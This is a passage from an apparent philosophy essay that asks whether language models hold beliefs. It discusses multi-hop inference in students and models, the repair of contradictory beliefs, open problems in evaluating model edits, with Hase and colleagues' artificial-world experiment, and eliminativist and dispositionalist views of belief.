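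A model whose multi-hop score matches these figures isn't necessarily as good or bad at inference as the students. The students saw each sentence once and must have forgotten some of them, whereas the better tests of models leave out facts that the model can't recall. In a similar experiment described below, students remembered 69% of the individual facts. If they forgot facts independently, they would have remembered both facts of a pair only about 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). Forgetting could therefore explain much of the students' failure.

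The students also had as long as they liked to answer. They took about 4.5 seconds on average when they succeeded and 13.5 seconds when they failed. A model that has to answer at once has no time to search its memory like this, so a model that can reason in writing is probably the fairer comparison. Even so, people combined separately learned facts about half the time after one reading, while the fine-tuned models that Balesni and colleagues tested did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though they had seen 30 wordings of each fact.

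In all these experiments, the question itself prompts people to make the connection. Wilson (2019), in *Learning in Leaps*, came closer to testing whether they make it unprompted. In this experiment, 28 students learned facts that supported two inferences in a row:

1. Apricots are also called golden apples, and the seeds of golden apples taste like almonds. So apricot seeds taste like almonds.
2. Fruit seeds that taste like almonds are called "stones". So apricot seeds are called "stones".

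For half of these chains, Wilson asked about the first conclusion before presenting the last fact. For the other half, she asked something else about the same subject, such as where apricots grow. Students got 65% of the questions about first conclusions right. At the end, she asked every student about every final conclusion, and they got 55% right. They did about a third of a standard deviation worse on the chains where she hadn't asked about the first conclusion, although they remembered the original facts equally well.

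So people don't always draw an intermediate conclusion unless someone asks for it, and asking helps them later. Written reasoning may help a model in a similar way by making it state the bridge entity. However, the experiment doesn't measure how often people notice a consequence when nobody asks about it, because the final question did ask. Guessing and prior knowledge also contributed to the correct answers. In a control experiment with ten students, those who had seen only one fact of a pair answered 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for those who had seen both.

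If these students believed what they read and remembered, belief doesn't require a person to draw every two-step conclusion, even when asked for it. Their failure is still compatible with Stich's weaker standard of potential paths, because any of them could presumably have drawn the conclusion if they had seen the two sentences side by side.

### Repairing a contradiction

A good reply to the argument from fragmentation is that a believer can miss a consequence, but has to recognize and correct the mistake when someone points it out. When Egan's friend flipped the switch and nothing happened, the friend could see the mistake at once. Somebody who noticed the conflict in Lewis's beliefs about Princeton would check the evidence for each and drop the one with the least support, a process Egan calls defragmentation.

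People don't fully meet this standard either. Ben remembers the email when he sees the bridge, and makes the same mistake the next day. Schwitzgebel also describes Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose snap judgments of her students are racist. Even if she knows this and tries hard to change, she may only partly succeed.

Egan also doubts that a unified mind is always better. A person who forms some beliefs unreliably may do well to keep them from influencing the others. Someone persuaded in a philosophy seminar that there is no causation should set that idea aside while playing billiards. Nobody needs to think about the streets of Baltimore while driving around New Brunswick. The norm should therefore be fairly modest, perhaps that believers try to resolve a contradiction when they notice it and it matters to what they are doing. That seems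 reasonable to ask of people, and we can ask it of models too.

Suppose an edited model answers that Sunak is the prime minister and that Carrie Johnson is the prime minister's wife, and a user objects that these answers conflict. If the model apologizes and changes the second answer, it may only be giving way to criticism. A useful test would therefore not tell the model which answer was wrong, and would include conversations in which the user complained about two consistent answers. It would also check consequences that nobody had mentioned, such as who the prime minister's parents-in-law are, since a model could correct the answer under discussion and leave the related ones unchanged.

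The correction would also have to last. A correction made in conversation is itself a contextual fact, so the next conversation starts with the same weights and the same contradiction. The model is then in Ben's position every morning, without even the chance that the email will eventually sink in. A developer could train the model on its own corrections, or the model could keep written notes, as language agents do. (If the believer is only a character in one conversation, as Keeling and Street suggest, a correction that lasts for the conversation may be all we can ask.)

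Slocum and colleagues' SDF models did badly by this standard because they usually explained contradictions away. People do this too, but it is close to the opposite of repair.

### Questions without a right answer

It isn't always clear whether a model's answer is wrong, and so whether the model has anything to repair. Hase and colleagues describe twelve open problems with model editing, several of which concern what a correct edit would be.

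Suppose we teach a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. Lewis proposed that we judge such cases by the possible world most similar to ours, but it is often unclear which one that is. More drastic edits are even harder to judge. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and told everyone that it was rock.

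Edits also lack the context a person would use to interpret them. A model trained to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" learns nothing about who made the claim or whether someone moved the tower there. The right conclusion also depends on the believer's other beliefs, so a strange answer after an edit might follow sensibly from a strange background belief. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier work on editing that checked for this.

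Many consequences are also matters of degree. If we learn that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, we should change our estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Even if they agreed on a figure, it would be hard to check whether the model had adopted it. A model can express 80% confidence in an answer by giving it a probability of 0.8, or by writing that it is 80% sure. An edit might change only one of these, and we don't know which better reflects what the model believes.

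To get questions with definite answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They took people, places and other things from Wikidata and generated a text of 204 million tokens about them, in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where someone studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a small language model (83 million weights) on this text from scratch, and compared it with an ideal reasoner that followed the rules of probability. The reasoner calculates the probability that a person has occupation o as

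P(o | person) = Σᵤ P(o | u) P(u | person),

where the sum runs over every place u where the person might have studied. It estimates the probabilities by counting sentences in the text. An edit counts as 1,000 new sentences, or as just enough of them to make the new fact at least 95% likely.

In one of their examples, an edit changes where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. Suppose that half of the people who studied there are politicians, compared with 2% of those from her old school. If the edit makes it 95% likely that she went to San Salvador and 5% likely that she went to her old school, the probability that she is a politician becomes 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.48. In the artificial world, her most likely occupation changes after the edit from Hollywood producer to politician.

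Hase and colleagues then edited the language model with a restricted form of fine-tuning that makes a rank-one change to each matrix it alters. The table shows how often the model's answers to related questions matched the ideal reasoner's, as a percentage, for edits that changed the reasoner's answer.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| A related fact about the same subject, which should change | 97 | 1 |
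| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91 | 90 |
| A related fact about another subject | 98 | 98 |

This looks like an extreme case of isolation, but the question had a definite answer only because of an unusual assumption. The ideal reasoner predicts Coates's occupation entirely from where she studied, and gives no special weight to sentences that state her occupation directly. The language model had been learning such sentences throughout its training. A person who had read many times that Coates was a Hollywood producer would probably still believe it after learning that she went to a different university, and we wouldn't call that irrational.

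The model may also never have learned how education and occupation are connected in this world. It could have scored 97% before the edit by memorizing each person's occupation separately. In that case it lacked the second premise, like someone who knows where Coates studied but not what graduates of that school do for work.

The results on logic avoid the first of these problems. Anyone who accepts that Coates studied at San Salvador University should also accept that "Coates studied at San Salvador University" is true. The edited model's outputs often broke this rule, and its average error in probability on such pairs rose from 0.38 to 0.53. But the error was already large before the edit, and Hase and colleagues say the model doesn't seem to have learned what "true", "not", "and" and "or" mean. They expect a larger model might do better.

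A failed ripple test may show that the new fact is isolated, but it may also mean that the question had no definite answer or that the model lacked another premise. A simple check is to put the new fact in the same model's prompt and ask again. If the model now gives the expected answer, the question has an answer the model can reach, and isolation becomes the more likely explanation for the earlier failure. Liu and colleagues' questions about stories of invented people pass this check fairly well, since the model answered over half of them correctly with the story in its prompt but only a few after a MEMIT edit. Questions like the one about the mother of Prince's new sibling do less well, since models often declined to answer them even with the fact in the prompt.

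This check can't show whether the model has beliefs that an edit could revise. Hase and colleagues point out that if an edit doesn't spread, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may only be imitating its training text. They see some hope in an earlier study, where models sometimes learned more during fine-tuning from sources that had proved informative than from noisy ones. This suggests that training may already give models some ability to weigh evidence.

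### Whether anything in a model is both discrete and integrated

Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs, because our everyday talk about them belongs to a false theory of the mind. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory works like their small network, then eliminativism is probably true of people, because such a network lacks the propositional modularity that everyday talk assumes. We don't know whether human memory works that way, but we do know that language models are networks. Combined with Stich's requirement of integration, the argument would go like this:

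1. A belief has to be discrete, and it has to be integrated with other beliefs.
2. A sentence in the prompt is discrete, since anyone can read it, or delete it and leave the rest. But it is only a sentence, and it can sit in a long document without affecting any of the model's answers.
3. Knowledge in the weights may be integrated, but it is spread over numbers that also serve many other facts.
4. So nothing in a model is both discrete and integrated, and models have no beliefs.

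The third premise is less secure than it was for the small network. In Shi's results, facts edited in with AlphaEdit were both somewhat discrete and somewhat integrated. The edits left nearly all similar facts unchanged, and they still combined well with other facts when the question named the edited subject. However, inserting a fact separately doesn't prove that the model stored its original facts separately. Other changes to weights have spread in ways that suggest stored facts overlap a good deal. For example, training on one false fact made models more likely to treat made-up rivers as real.

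A more basic objection to the second premise is that no sentence is integrated by itself. Even if people had sentences in their heads, as Fodor thought, those sentences would be beliefs only because of what the rest of the mind did with them. We should therefore consider the sentence together with the processing that uses it, and this combination can be both discrete and integrated. *AI Wellbeing* defends something similar for language agents, whose written records are supposed to play the role that everyday psychology gives to beliefs. It allows that some philosophers would disagree, since those who define belief by the detailed workings of human psychology may think that a language agent is built too differently to have beliefs.

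One objection to this reply is that a sentence stops being discrete once the model processes it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that language models process continuous vectors, not separate propositions. But we can still find out what a particular sentence contributes, using an experiment that nobody can do on Inspector Clouseau. Suppose a model is given both of his facts, that the hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and concludes that the butler is lying. We can delete the sentence about the hotel and run the model again, then restore it and do the same with the sentence about the train. If only the first deletion changes the conclusion, the model was relying on the sentence about the hotel. If neither does, each fact may have been enough alone, or the conclusion may have had some other basis.

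A more serious difficulty is that a sentence in the prompt usually has to combine with stored knowledge. To get from Sunak to his wife, the model needs a fact that only its weights contain. Stich's network joins beliefs to other beliefs. If stored knowledge isn't discrete enough to count, then the sentence about Sunak is a belief that mostly combines with things that aren't. We could have the model write down everything it knows, but it would still need the knowledge in its weights to understand its own notes. So the reply shows that discreteness and integration can go together, without showing that a model has the kind of network that Stich described. (Nor does it show that the model believes the sentence rather than supposing it.)

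Dispositionalists avoid the problem by rejecting the first premise. They hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways, whatever happens inside the believer. Schwitzgebel quotes Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person says so without hesitation, objects when others deny it, draws conclusions from it, skates warily and warns other skaters. Drawing conclusions is one of these dispositions, so integration still counts toward belief, but none of them requires a separate item in the head.

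Several writers on language models take a broadly similar approach. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, holds that the idea of belief is tied to behaviour. He says that models don't literally have beliefs, meaning that the word isn't always appropriate for a model even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) defends using the word, partly because many stricter definitions would exclude beliefs that people really have.

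This reply seems sound about discreteness. We ascribe beliefs to one another without knowing how brains store them, and if neuroscientists found that memories overlap completely, few people would conclude that nobody had ever believed anything. Fragmentation also fits better with dispositions than with separate sentences. Lewis's two pictures of Princeton are more like maps than sentences, and a map doesn't contain a separate item for each fact someone can read off it.

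But if beliefs aren't discrete, and Clouseau's belief about the hotel is only a pattern in what he tends to do, it is harder to say that this belief, and not the one about the train, led him to suspect the butler. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could say that the dispositionalist has kept the word "belief" but dropped part of what people use it to explain. Good predictions may not settle whether something has beliefs either. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) notes that many philosophers would treat a successful explanation in terms of beliefs as some evidence for them. Others would explain the same behaviour with representational states of a more general kind, which would include Stich's stored grammar rules.

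Dispositions also come in degrees, so a model will often only partly believe something. Ryle's skater shudders and pictures disasters, and a language model probably has no such reactions. Setting those aside, an edited fact and a contextual fact can each fit part of the pattern. A model keeps an edited fact from one conversation to the next but often draws few conclusions from it. It draws more conclusions from a contextual fact but may abandon that fact when someone objects. Schwitzgebel would advise describing these differences rather than insisting on a yes or no.

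Schwitzgebel also gives some guidance on which failures to excuse. A skater who believes the ice is thin may not warn the others because she hasn't seen them, and this doesn't count against her believing it. But if we excused every failure, we could ascribe any belief to anyone, so he suggests rejecting an excuse that would make the ascription useless. By that rule, we might excuse a model that misses a two-hop question when it has no chance to reason in writing, since it can still use the fact whenever it has that chance. But we shouldn't excuse one that uses the fact about Britain's prime minister only when the question contains the words "United Kingdom".
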